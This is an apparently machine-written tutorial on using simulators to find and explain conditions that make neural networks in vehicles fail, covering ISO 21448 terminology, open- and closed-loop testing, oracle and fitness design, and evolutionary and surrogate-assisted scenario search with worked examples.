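# Finding and explaining hazard-triggering events in neural network systems with simulators

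## What a hazard-triggering event is

A hazard-triggering event is a condition, or a combination of conditions, that makes a neural network in a safety-critical system give a wrong output and so may contribute to an accident. For example, a network that uses camera images to estimate where a driver is looking may get it wrong when her head is turned and her face is poorly lit. Engineers look for such conditions before a product reaches the road, often with a simulator, a program that produces artificial images or drives from a list of settings. Much of their safety vocabulary comes from ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles (International Organization for Standardization, 2022).

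ISO illustrates the central term with a car on a highway. The car has automated emergency braking, a system that brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision with the vehicle ahead. The system misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle, and the car brakes. ISO does not specify how hard or for how long.

### From a road sign to a collision

The causal chain begins with a *triggering condition*, which is a specific condition of a scenario that starts a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. A scenario is a situation that unfolds over time, not a snapshot. In ISO's usage, the triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the misidentification of the road sign, not the sign itself. The car has presumably passed thousands of signs without braking, so something about this one was different, perhaps low sun behind it or a bend that put it straight ahead. Most of the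 effort goes into finding out what it was. Several conditions may also build up gradually and have the effect only in combination.

The condition activates a *functional insufficiency*, a weakness already in the system. The weakness can be in the specification, as when nobody listed an uncommon sign among the things the system must handle, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short. The braking example is a performance weakness because the classification is not accurate enough. Such weaknesses lead to hazards only in specific driving scenarios, as *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) points out for path-planning software, and they can go unnoticed until one of those scenarios occurs.

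In this example, the weakness is in one element of the car, the part that interprets the sensor data. When such a weakness makes an element pass on something wrong, ISO calls this immediate result an *output insufficiency*. Alone or together with wrong outputs from other elements, it contributes to *hazardous behaviour*, a term ISO uses only for the vehicle as a whole, and which here means braking without cause.

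A *hazard* is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) extends the same example and names two hazards: a vehicle behind may run into the car, and people inside may fall. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on the surroundings. The braking harms nobody on an empty road, but if a truck is close behind, the outcome depends on whether its driver can react in time. ISO lets engineers drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis only if each of its hazards is either controllable in general or harmless. A rear-end collision is neither, so the braking has to stay in the analysis.

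### Why there is no broken part to find

In this story, the sensor delivers good data and the processor computes correctly, so nothing has failed in the ordinary sense. If a mechanic replaced every component with a new one of the same type, the system would still brake at the same sign. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, both random hardware failures and systematic faults such as software bugs. ISO notes that this series is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe. ISO 21448 covers cases where that assumption is false and the system is dangerous even when it works as built.

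ISO acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could be considered a kind of systematic fault, but it keeps the two separate because they need different remedies. An undemanding rating under ISO 26262 therefore doesn't show that a component is safe. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module for which ISO 26262 requires only ordinary quality management. The module may still misidentify objects under specific conditions and create a hazard, even with all its hardware intact.

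In hand-written software, an engineer might find the weakness by reading the code. It would contain some test for what counts as a vehicle, and a reviewer might notice that a large flat rectangle passes it. A trained network has no such test to read. Developers specify the task and supply labelled examples, and training then adjusts a very large number of numerical weights, none of which stands for "sign" or "vehicle" on its own. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a factual black box for engineers and adds that slight variations in the input can change the output considerably. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) described the same difficulty to a conference of civil aviation authorities, saying that nobody can separate a learned model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it. Requirements, which in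 conventional development pass down from the system to its parts, may not describe that behaviour fully.

Nolte and colleagues also warn against blaming machine learning for too much. No developer can foresee every situation on public roads, and a system without any learned component would meet the same unforeseen signs. That seems right, and ISO's braking example does not mention a neural network. But a network does change how engineers can find the weakness. They cannot find it by reading the specification or the code, so they have to run the network on many inputs and check the outputs.

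### Network failure and hazardous behaviour

A *network failure* is an output that is wrong or off by more than a set tolerance. In *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) define such failures for networks that analyse pictures of people in cars. A network that chooses among classes, such as head directions, fails when it picks the wrong class. A network that outputs a number fails when that number differs from the true value by more than a threshold, which a domain expert must set.

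A failure in this sense may have no consequence for the vehicle. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) study networks that draw boxes around cars in data from a lidar, a laser scanner. A wrong box can make the vehicle brake for an object that does not exist, as in the road-sign case. But Patel and Jung also count a second box around the same car as wrong, and a duplicate seems unlikely to make much difference to how the vehicle drives. Their system also discards a box when several separately trained networks disagree too much, so some wrong boxes never reach the software that plans the vehicle's movements.

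Hazardous behaviour can also arise without any network failure, if the planning software reacts badly to a correct detection. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) models both routes to an accident. In one set of experiments, the driving policy (the rules by which the vehicle chooses its actions) fails at a rate between one in a million and one in a hundred thousand even after a timely and correct detection, and more often after a late one. The additional failures after late detection lead to an accident only when perception and policy both mishandle the same instance of a hazard. Because perception failures are rare in the model, the policy's own failure rate affects safety more. The modellers chose these rates as inputs, so the result is weak evidence about any actual car, but it shows that a network's error rate can differ greatly from a vehicle's accident rate.

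The separation matters even more for cameras that watch the driver, because a network that misjudges whether a driver is drowsy neither brakes nor steers. ISO gives the example of a highway assistant that requires an attentive driver and a camera that checks for inattention. Harm occurs only if the driver is inattentive while one triggering condition sends the car along a wrong path and another keeps the camera system from detecting the inattention in time. ISO counts only the wrong path as hazardous behaviour. It treats the camera's failure as the loss of a safeguard, which belongs to a separate branch of the chain.

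Fahmy and colleagues work with a shorter chain. They give the name "hazard-triggering events" to the causes of network failures, so that a shadow on a turned face qualifies as soon as it leads to a wrong output, whatever the vehicle does next. This skips a step, the one from the wrong output to the behaviour of the vehicle. The wording has a history. Fahmy and colleagues cite the 2019 forerunner of the standard, in which ISO (2019) used the term "triggering event", and the 2022 edition replaced it with "triggering condition". The newer term fits better, since ISO defines an event as an occurrence at a point in time and low light can last all night. (The vocabulary may shift again, as ISO has registered a second edition as a project.)

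A search that looks only at network failures finds what ISO now calls *potential* triggering conditions, which nobody has yet shown can start a hazardous reaction. Patel and Jung treat rain and far distance as conditions of this kind. Somebody still has to find out what the vehicle does when the network fails. Nolte and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, stress that safety is a property of the system and that research has not yet connected the usual performance figures for networks with system-level measures of safety.

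### Known and unknown scenarios

A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions under which its makers specify that it should work, for example dry highways in daylight. ISO sorts scenarios within this domain by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas as shown below. The aims in the last column follow the 2019 edition.

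| Area | Scenarios | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Keep or enlarge |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Shrink, by improving the function or restricting its use |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Shrink as far as an acceptable effort allows |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | None (ISO lists it for completeness) |

Engineers use a simulator search to shrink Area 3. Suppose a search finds the road sign with low sun behind it, which nobody at the manufacturer knew about. The scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, as ISO prescribes for every hazardous scenario that developers detect. The car is still as dangerous as before, and the scenario moves to Area 1 only when engineers improve the detector or keep the system from operating in such light.

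A discovery matters more when its triggering condition has higher *exposure*, meaning that it occurs more often in real operation. The number of scenarios discovered is therefore a poor measure of progress, because one condition that occurs on every evening commute can matter more than a hundred that drivers meet once a decade. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has dealt with the known problems, including the risk from whatever is still in Area 3. For Area 3, ISO recommends exploring scenarios in the real world and testing fleets over long periods, according to Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the standard. A simulator search can add to the evidence from these methods.

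### The simulator as a function

A search can treat a simulator as a function S that turns a list of parameter values, p = (p₁, …, pₙ), into an image, S(p). For an in-car camera, the list might hold three angles that set the position of the head and another that sets the direction of the light. Because the engineers choose the head angles, they can also compute the correct output, y(p), without anyone labelling the image. A classifier f fails at p when f(S(p)) ≠ y(p), and a network f that outputs a number fails when |f(S(p)) − y(p)| is greater than the tolerance. Searching for triggering conditions means searching for the values of p at which the network fails.

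The same idea extends from images to driving. The parameters now describe a scenario, such as the speed of the vehicle ahead or the height of the sun, and the simulator produces a whole run. At each moment it computes what the sensors would register, and the driving software's reaction changes what they register next. A run can show the hazardous behaviour itself, such as a car braking for a sign, while a single image can show only a network failure.

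The traditional alternative is to sort failing images by eye. Fahmy and colleagues describe engineers testing the network on real photographs, then searching the ones it failed on for something in common. This takes a lot of work because there are many images and each must be compared with the others. An engineer can also easily miss part of the pattern, for example by noticing that all the faces in a group point left but overlooking that the failures also depend on the angle of the light. With simulated images, the head direction and light angle are numbers in a table, so an algorithm can look for the pattern. Engineers can also run experiments that existing photographs don't allow, such as holding the head at 60 degrees and moving only the lamp to see whether the failure goes away.

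Fahmy and colleagues look for a range of values on which the network fails, such as heads turned more than 40 degrees, rather than a single failure, such as one on a head turned 43 degrees. Hardly any driver will ever again hold her head at exactly 43 degrees in exactly the same light, so it makes little sense to estimate exposure for that single case. A manufacturer can, however, estimate how often drivers turn their heads past 40 degrees with a shadow on the face. Fahmy and colleagues obtain such descriptions by using a simulator to recreate real photographs on which the network fails.

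A search can only trace failures to features that the simulator has parameters for. If the simulator cannot put glasses on a face, no search will trace a failure to glasses, however many images it generates.

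## Defining the test: system boundary, parameters and failure rule

Before a search begins, engineers have to decide how much of the system to include in the simulator, which parameters to vary and over what ranges, and which outcomes count as failures. These choices stay fixed during the search, so if the failure rule is wrong, a better algorithm will find the wrong runs faster.

### Open loop or closed loop

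In an *open-loop* (or offline) test, engineers run the network on a fixed set of images and compare each output with the correct one. The outputs don't affect later images. In a *closed-loop* (or online) test, the network drives a simulated car. If it steers too far left, the car moves left, and the next camera image shows the road from that position. Open-loop tests take much less computation, but they reveal only network failures.

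An open-loop test misses little for a network that estimates where a driver is looking, because the estimate doesn't move the driver's head. Steering is different because it changes the network's later inputs. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) compares two driving models with similar average errors on recorded data, where a short, large mistake barely changes the average. One model completed most of its trial drives, while the other crashed in every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

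Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. They took three steering networks from a public competition and generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. In the open-loop test, the simulator supplied the correct steering angle for each image, and a network failed a scenario if its average error reached 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. The two limits are related, because a car travelling at 30 km/h and 2.5 degrees off course drifts one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds.

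| Network | Scenarios failed in closed loop | Of these, passed in open loop | Failed in open loop only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 of 90 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 of 90 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 of 90 | 53 | 1 |

Open-loop testing missed more than half of the closed-loop failures for every network. In one run the steering error stayed below 1 degree, but small errors added up and left the car more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as a straight road, under which open-loop testing could replace the more resource-intensive closed-loop testing. The most reliable condition held in only about 71% of cases.

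Two years later, in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated an earlier, smaller version of this experiment, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They objected to the averaging because a long stretch of good driving can hide a few bad seconds before the car leaves the road. They also objected to taking the correct answers from the simulator's autopilot, which followed its own path and so had never received the images that the network received close to a crash.

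Stocco and colleagues provoked failures in a small radio-controlled car and a simulated copy of it by adding fog, blur and other disturbances to the camera images. They scored only the three seconds before the car left the track, and took the correct answer for each image from the most similar labelled image of the same stretch. Scored this way, the two kinds of test mostly agreed. The result supports explaining a crash by the network's errors, but it helps less with prediction, because an engineer can pick out the last three seconds only after a closed-loop run has shown when the car left the track.

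Newer work on larger driving models mostly supports Ul Haq and colleagues' conclusions. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, ran 82 variants of a driving model in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Two open-loop error measures recommended in earlier research correlated with the closed-loop driving score at only 0.22 and 0.56. Giving more weight to errors on images where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for whole driving systems. The distance between a system's planned path and the reference path in the test data was almost no help in predicting its closed-loop score. A different open-loop score, which checks the planned path for collisions, leaving the road and progress, ranked eight systems almost as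 the closed-loop test did (a rank correlation of 0.90). That is useful for choosing between systems, but a search for triggering conditions needs the right verdict on each scenario, which is harder to achieve.

The most direct evidence on individual conditions comes from a full-size car. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, applied 72 kinds of disturbance to recorded camera and lidar data, then injected those that ran fast enough into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen on a public street. Artificial raindrops changed the steering network's output considerably on the recordings, but the car completed its route even at the highest severity. An image filter that produced about an eighth of the raindrops' average squared error led to a collision. In the lidar tests, thinning out the laser points reduced detections by about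 a quarter and caused no failure, while noise on individual objects reduced them by 3% and led to a collision at every severity. During the drives, parked vehicles sometimes disappeared briefly from the detector's output, which may have kept the planning software from settling on a path.

So an open-loop pass doesn't show that a condition is safe. A large open-loop error isn't always a reliable sign of trouble either, as the raindrops show, although Ul Haq and colleagues could treat it as one.

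*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces such disagreements partly to the situations that the network faces in each kind of test. Recorded images come from positions that a competent driver reached, so few of them show the view from a car that is already pointing the wrong way. A closed-loop test puts the network in positions that its own driving has led to. In one example from *LaWanle* (2026), a model completes a turn at a junction, but rotating the car by only 4 degrees at the entry makes it leave the road.

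### Parameters and their ranges

The operational design domain, the set of conditions a system is designed for, determines which parameters to vary and over what range. If the domain is city streets up to 50 km/h, in daylight and rain, then the car's speed, the sun's height and the rain's strength become parameters, and the speed range ends at about 14 m/s. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, describe the usual progression from general to specific scenarios. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A *logical* scenario gives each parameter a range, and often a distribution. A *concrete* scenario fixes every value so that the simulator can run it. A search takes a logical scenario as input and returns concrete ones.

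The number of parameters varies widely. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) describes a pedestrian crossing with three: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. Its highway scenario has eleven, including the number of lanes (two to five) and the number of other vehicles (two to four). The ranges for the crossing come from earlier studies and trial runs, which is reasonable for comparing search methods. A manufacturer, however, has to trace each range back to the operational design domain, because an untested part of the domain looks the same in the results as a part without failures.

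Ul Haq and colleagues built a larger list of 32 attributes describing the road, vehicle, weather and surroundings. They started with attributes they could observe in real recordings and added any others the simulator could change. The recordings contained only sunny weather, so the rain and snow came from the simulator. Each added parameter makes the space harder to search. This list allows more than four billion combinations, and a single closed-loop run could take 20 to 30 minutes.

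Many of the combinations make no sense, so engineers write constraints to exclude them before the simulator runs. In Ul Haq and colleagues' list, for example, the attribute for weather conditions may take a value only when it rains or snows, and a vehicle may not exceed 20 km/h on a steep curve. Constraints like the one on speed need more thought because they mix physical limits with good behaviour. Real drivers do take curves too fast, so a constraint that prevents other vehicles from doing so removes a real hazard from the test.

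### The oracle and the fitness function

An *oracle* is the rule that sorts finished runs into passes and failures. Engineers can rarely write a good oracle for a steering network's individual outputs. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that the best steering angle for a new situation is generally unknown, and that the right angle for a bend depends on the car's speed. It therefore counts a run as a failure when the network's outputs make the whole system violate a requirement, such as staying in the lane.

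Pass-or-fail results give a search little guidance because they don't show how close each run came to failing. Suppose the car passes a pedestrian at 8 metres in one run and at 1.2 metres in another. Both runs pass, but scenarios similar to the second are more likely to fail. A *fitness function* scores each run by how close it came to the outcome the search is looking for. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of using the smallest distance to other vehicles in a search for collisions.

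Engineers can derive both from one written requirement with *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Take the requirement "always keep more than 1 metre away from the pedestrian", and let d(t) be the distance in metres at time t. At each moment the car has a margin of d(t) − 1. The word "always" means that the worst moment decides, so for a run that lasts until time T the margin of the whole run is

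ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of (d(t) − 1).

This number is the *robustness* of the run. A positive value means the car met the requirement by that margin, and a negative value means the car violated it. The sign therefore serves as the oracle, and the value of ρ is the fitness function, which a search tries to minimize.

Other requirements need something to happen only once, such as "slow down to less than 2 m/s at some point in the first 4 seconds". Here the best moment decides, so "eventually" takes the maximum. With v(t) for the speed,

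ρ = max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 4 of (2 − v(t)).

Engineers take the smaller of two margins when the requirements are joined by "and", and the larger when they are joined by "or". This works badly when the quantities differ in scale. A car's margin in its lane is a fraction of a metre, while its margin to the vehicle ahead may be 30 metres, so the smaller number is nearly always the lane margin, and the distance to the vehicle ahead rarely affects the search. Dividing each margin by a typical value for its quantity helps.

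### A pedestrian 25 metres ahead

In a simple example, a car drives at 14 m/s towards a pedestrian standing 25 metres ahead. It takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 14 × 0.5 = 7 metres before it starts to brake and another 14² / (2 × 6) = 16.3 metres while braking. It stops after 23.3 metres, 1.7 metres short of the pedestrian.

Now suppose the network detects the pedestrian 0.3 seconds later. The car travels another 4.2 metres at 14 m/s, which leaves 13.8 metres for braking. It reaches the pedestrian at √(14² − 2 × 6 × 13.8), or about 5.5 m/s.

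| Speed | Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Outcome | ρ (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 0.5 s | 23.3 m | Stops 1.7 m short | +0.7 |
| 14 m/s | 0.8 s | 27.5 m | Hits at 5.5 m/s | −1.0 |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 13.3 m | Stops 11.7 m short | +10.7 |
| 10 m/s | 0.8 s | 16.3 m | Stops 8.7 m short | +7.7 |

The late detection is the same network failure at both speeds, and an open-loop test would score it the same. But it affects whether the car meets the 1-metre requirement only between about 12.8 and 14.2 m/s. At lower speeds, including 10 m/s, the car stops in time despite the late detection, and at higher speeds it breaks the requirement even with prompt detection.

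A fitness function based only on distance also can't distinguish minor crashes from serious ones. In the example, once the car touches the pedestrian, d(t) is zero and ρ is −1, whether the car is moving at 1 m/s or 10 m/s. Engineers therefore often add the speed at impact as another objective, so that the search favors more serious crashes.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

At 14 m/s, the same car needs 16.3 metres to stop even if it starts braking immediately. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time, whatever the network outputs. A search can produce many runs like this, which break the requirement but contain no information about the network.

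Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, deal with this problem on a simulated highway, where an algorithm controls a second car and tries to make the tested car crash. They accept a crash as a valid failure only if the tested car had room to react when the other car began its manoeuvre. For two cars in the same lane, the room it needs is

d_safe = v_f × τ + (v_f² − v_l²) / (2b) + d_min,

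where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and the leading car, τ is the reaction time, b is the braking deceleration of both cars and d_min is a minimum gap. Humeniuk and colleagues set τ to 0.2 seconds, b to 5 m/s² and d_min to 5 metres. If the tested car drives at 30 m/s and the other car cuts in at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 6 + 27.5 + 5 = 38.5 metres. Rules in signal temporal logic then discard every crash in which the other car cut in or braked at less than the safe distance, or accelerated into the tested car from behind.

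Increasing the reaction time from 0.2 seconds to one second raises the safe distance in this example to 62.5 metres. A crash after a cut-in at 50 metres then counts as an invalid run instead of the tested car's fault. Because the reaction time sets how well the car has to drive, it belongs in the requirements, where others can challenge it.

A more general method is to search for a plan that would have succeeded in the same situation, and to attribute the failure to the system only if such a plan exists. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses this method on test cases that include an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The method works only in simulations without randomness, since otherwise a plan that succeeds once may fail the next time.

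Recorded traffic also creates invalid crashes. *DriveE2E* (2025) lets the tested car drive freely while all other vehicles repeat paths from real recordings. This keeps the traffic realistic, but the other vehicles do not react to the tested car. If it brakes earlier than the original driver did, the vehicle behind may run into it, even though a real driver would have slowed down.

Such filters can also discard too much. When a child runs out from between parked cars, the crash may be unavoidable from that moment on, but a careful driver would have slowed down before reaching the cars. A filter that considers only what the car could have done after the child appeared would discard this crash even if the car had been going too fast.

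### How mistakes show in the results

Some of the failures that *Drivora* finds involve no collision. In one, a driving system mistakes a speed-limit sign for a stop sign and stays stopped for a long time. An oracle that checks only for collisions would pass this run. An oracle that is too strict flags many runs in which an engineer can find nothing wrong. Engineers can detect both problems by watching a sample of passed and failed runs.

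An oracle's verdict can also depend on something irrelevant. In the only two scenarios where Ul Haq and colleagues' networks failed in open loop but passed in closed loop, the road was too short for the car to drift past the limit. Such verdicts change when engineers lengthen the run or move the threshold slightly. If the simulator has stored the car's path, engineers can try another threshold without running a new simulation.

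A missing parameter is harder to notice. If it varies without being recorded, runs with identical settings sometimes pass and sometimes fail. Sorokin and colleagues avoid one source of this inconsistency by including the random seed that controls the other vehicles in their parameters. A missing parameter may also vary with a listed one. Pedestrians in *Drivora* have a model, a route and a start time, but no separate setting for clothing. If a detector misses people in dark coats, the failures will be concentrated in certain pedestrian models, and someone has to inspect those models to find what they have in common. If the missing parameter never varies, as in a simulator that always shows dry roads, engineers can find the gap only by comparing the parameter list with the operational design domain or with failures from real driving.

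A fitness function that rewards trivial crashes is easier to detect. If it measures only distance, the search soon reaches the highest speed and shortest gap that the parameter ranges allow, and the failures cluster there. Engineers can check these failures by rerunning them with the pedestrian's true position, taken from the simulator, in place of the network's output. If the car still crashes, late or wrong detection was not the cause.

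Combined scores can mislead a search in a different way. The closed-loop driving score that Wang and colleagues describe is multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and, under one version of the rules, 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly. Two instances of slow driving therefore multiply the score by 0.49, a slightly heavier penalty than for hitting a pedestrian. A search for the lowest score could return many slow drives in which nobody was in danger.

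## Searching for hazardous scenarios

Once engineers have chosen the parameters, their ranges and the failure rule, they have to decide which scenarios to simulate. This decision matters most when simulations are slow and failures are rare.

### Random and space-filling sampling

The simplest method draws every parameter value at random from its range, runs the scenario and repeats. If a fraction p of the parameter space leads to failure, the probability that n random runs include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding a failure takes about 300 runs when one scenario in a hundred fails, and about 30,000 when one in ten thousand does. *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) tested an emergency braking system in a simulator that needed 1.2 minutes per run on average. At that speed, 300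 runs take six hours and 30,000 take 25 days.

Random sampling is enough when failures are common or each run takes little computing time. The runs don't depend on one another, so engineers can spread them over any number of computers. The share of failing runs also estimates the share of the parameter space that fails. A guided search doesn't provide this estimate, because it concentrates its runs in regions where the system did badly.

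Random points leave gaps in some places and bunch up in others. *Space-filling* methods spread them more evenly. A grid does this, but with ten values per parameter it takes 1,000 runs for three parameters and 100 billion for eleven. Latin hypercube sampling divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice exactly once, so even 50 runs spread across the whole range of each parameter. For settings chosen from a list, such as road type, engineers can cover every combination of a few settings at a time. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) needed 587 scenarios to cover every combination of four settings at a time in the driving tests for *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*.

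A more elaborate search method should beat random sampling given the same simulation time, over enough repetitions to rule out luck, because finding violations doesn't by itself show that the method works. Ul Haq and colleagues tested a driving system called Pylot against six requirements, such as obeying traffic lights and avoiding pedestrians. They gave each search method two hours and repeated the experiment 20 times. Two established search algorithms, MOSA and FITEST, did not find violations of significantly more requirements than random sampling did. The simulator was so slow that the two algorithms completed only about five rounds of improvement.

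### An evolutionary search, step by step

An evolutionary search keeps a set of scenarios, called the population, and repeatedly replaces the weaker ones with variations on the stronger ones. *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) presented NSGA-II, one of the best-known evolutionary searches, which handles several objectives without combining them into one score.

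The pedestrian example is small enough to work through by hand. The car again brakes at 6 m/s², and the search varies the car's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian steps out and the height of the sun. Suppose the car starts to brake after 0.5 seconds, or after 1 second if the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon, where it dazzles the camera. This rule replaces the simulator, and the search algorithm receives only the results.

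Each run gets two scores, and the search maximises both. *Severity* is the speed at impact in m/s or, if the car stops in time, minus the remaining gap in metres. *Room* is the distance to the pedestrian minus v²/(2 × 6), the distance the car needs to stop from speed v if it brakes immediately at 6 m/s². A crash with a lot of room was easy to avoid, so it is better evidence of a weakness in the system. The scores conflict because a pedestrian who steps out closer to the car makes the crash worse but leaves less room.

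The table lists four starting scenarios, A to D, and the four offspring that the algorithm derives from them.

| Scenario | Speed | Distance | Sun | Severity | Room | Front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 m/s | 25 m | 40° | −1.7 | 8.7 | 2 |
| B | 12 m/s | 20 m | 5° | 6.9 | 8.0 | 2 |
| C | 10 m/s | 12 m | 30° | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3 |
| D | 13 m/s | 28 m | 20° | −7.4 | 13.9 | 2 |
| E (from A and B) | 14 m/s | 25 m | 5° | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1 |
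| F (from A and B) | 12 m/s | 20 m | 40° | −2.0 | 8.0 | 3 |
| G (from B and D) | 13 m/s | 28 m | 5° | −0.9 | 13.9 | 1 |
| H (from B and D) | 12 m/s | 17 m | 20° | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3 |

The algorithm simulates the initial population, scenarios A to D, and sorts them into groups called fronts. One scenario *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. B dominates C, but A, B and D don't dominate one another, so these three form the first front and C forms the second.

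Next, the algorithm selects parents by repeatedly drawing two scenarios at random and keeping the one from the better front. Suppose this produces the pairs A and B, and B and D. *Crossover* mixes the values of each pair. Here it swaps the heights of the sun, so E is scenario A with the low sun of B. (For numerical parameters, engineers more often use a version that creates new values close to those of the parents.) *Mutation* then shifts a few values at random. In H, it moves the pedestrian from 20 to 17 metres.

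After simulating the offspring, the algorithm merges them with their parents and sorts all eight, which gives the fronts in the table. E dominates A and B, G dominates D, and nothing dominates E or G, so these two survive. Two places remain for the three scenarios in the second front. To fill them, the algorithm calculates each scenario's *crowding distance*, which measures how far its scores lie from those of its neighbours. It lines up the front by one objective at a time and gives the scenarios at both ends an infinite distance. For any other scenario i, it adds up

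(fₘ(i+1) − fₘ(i−1)) / (fₘ,max − fₘ,min)

over all objectives m. The numerator is the difference between the scores of the two neighbours, and the denominator is the range of scores on that objective. B and D are at the ends, so they stay. A has a distance of 1 + 1 = 2 and drops out.

The new population is B, D, E and G. Three of these have a low sun, compared with one of the original four, although the algorithm had no information about glare. In E, the low sun alone has turned a stop 1.7 metres short of the pedestrian into a crash at 8 m/s.

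Each round is called a *generation*, and the search continues until time runs out or the scores stop improving. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used a population of 100 and stopped after 24 hours. The initial population took about two hours to simulate, and the search completed 22 generations on average.

The final population can include scenarios that are not failures. In the example, D survives because it has so much room, even though the car stops 7.4 metres short. The oracle still has to pick out the failures, and in 15 searches by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues it found 411 among the 708 distinct scenarios that NSGA-II generated. A good spread of scores also doesn't guarantee a good spread of causes, because two crashes with the same severity and room count as close neighbours even if glare caused one and heavy rain the other. Fahmy and colleagues use a modified NSGA-II in their work on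 in-car images.

### Getting more out of each simulation

Engineers call searching for a violation of a requirement *falsification*, because a single violation disproves the claim that the system always meets the requirement. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) groups falsification methods by how much computation each test takes. When a test takes little computation, engineers can use methods that need many samples, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo. This is a random walk through the parameter space that favours steps towards failure but sometimes accepts a step away from failure, which helps the walk leave one failure region and find another. When a test takes a lot of computation, engineers can use a statistical model to choose each one.

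*Bayesian optimisation* fits a model to the runs so far and uses it to predict a safety margin μ and an uncertainty σ for any untried scenario. The search simulates the scenario with the lowest μ − κσ, where the engineers set κ. Suppose the model predicts 2 ± 0.5 metres for one scenario and 4 ± 2 metres for another. With κ = 2, the values are 1 and 0, so the search tries the second scenario, which looks safer but might turn out much worse. With κ = 1, they are 1.5 and 2, so it tries the first. The method suits problems with few parameters, because the number of runs needed for a useful model grows quickly with the number of parameters. In its basic form, it also picks one scenario at a time, which leaves parallel simulators idle.

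Ul Haq and colleagues combine the idea with an evolutionary search in a method called SAMOTA, which treats each requirement as a separate objective and tries to violate them all. For each requirement not yet violated, it trains three kinds of *surrogate model*, which predict a scenario's score without running the simulator. It then evolves scenarios for many generations using only these predictions, and simulates two per requirement, the one with the worst predicted outcome and the one for which the three predictions differ most. Simulating the second improves the models where they are least reliable. SAMOTA also takes the best 20% of all runs, groups those that lie close together, and fits a separate model to each group to search it more finely. It counts only violations that occur in simulation, so a wrong prediction can waste a run but cannot create a false failure.

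In the two-hour experiment, SAMOTA ran for more than 800 generations and found violations of significantly more requirements than random sampling, MOSA or FITEST. Because it needs data to work well, it was slower than MOSA for the first 40 minutes when it started without any earlier runs. Supplying the 587 space-filling runs in advance removed this delay but made no difference after 80 minutes. Ul Haq and colleagues expect the lead over MOSA and FITEST to shrink if all the methods run for much longer.

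Predictions can also help engineers decide which old tests to repeat. In *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict the outcomes of 6,122 lane-keeping tests, half of which had made the car leave its lane. Classifiers that used both the shape of the road and the car's behaviour did better than those that used only one of them. Because the car's speed and steering are known only during or after a run, the result is more useful for choosing which tests to rerun after a software update than for choosing new scenarios.

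### Decision trees that steer the search

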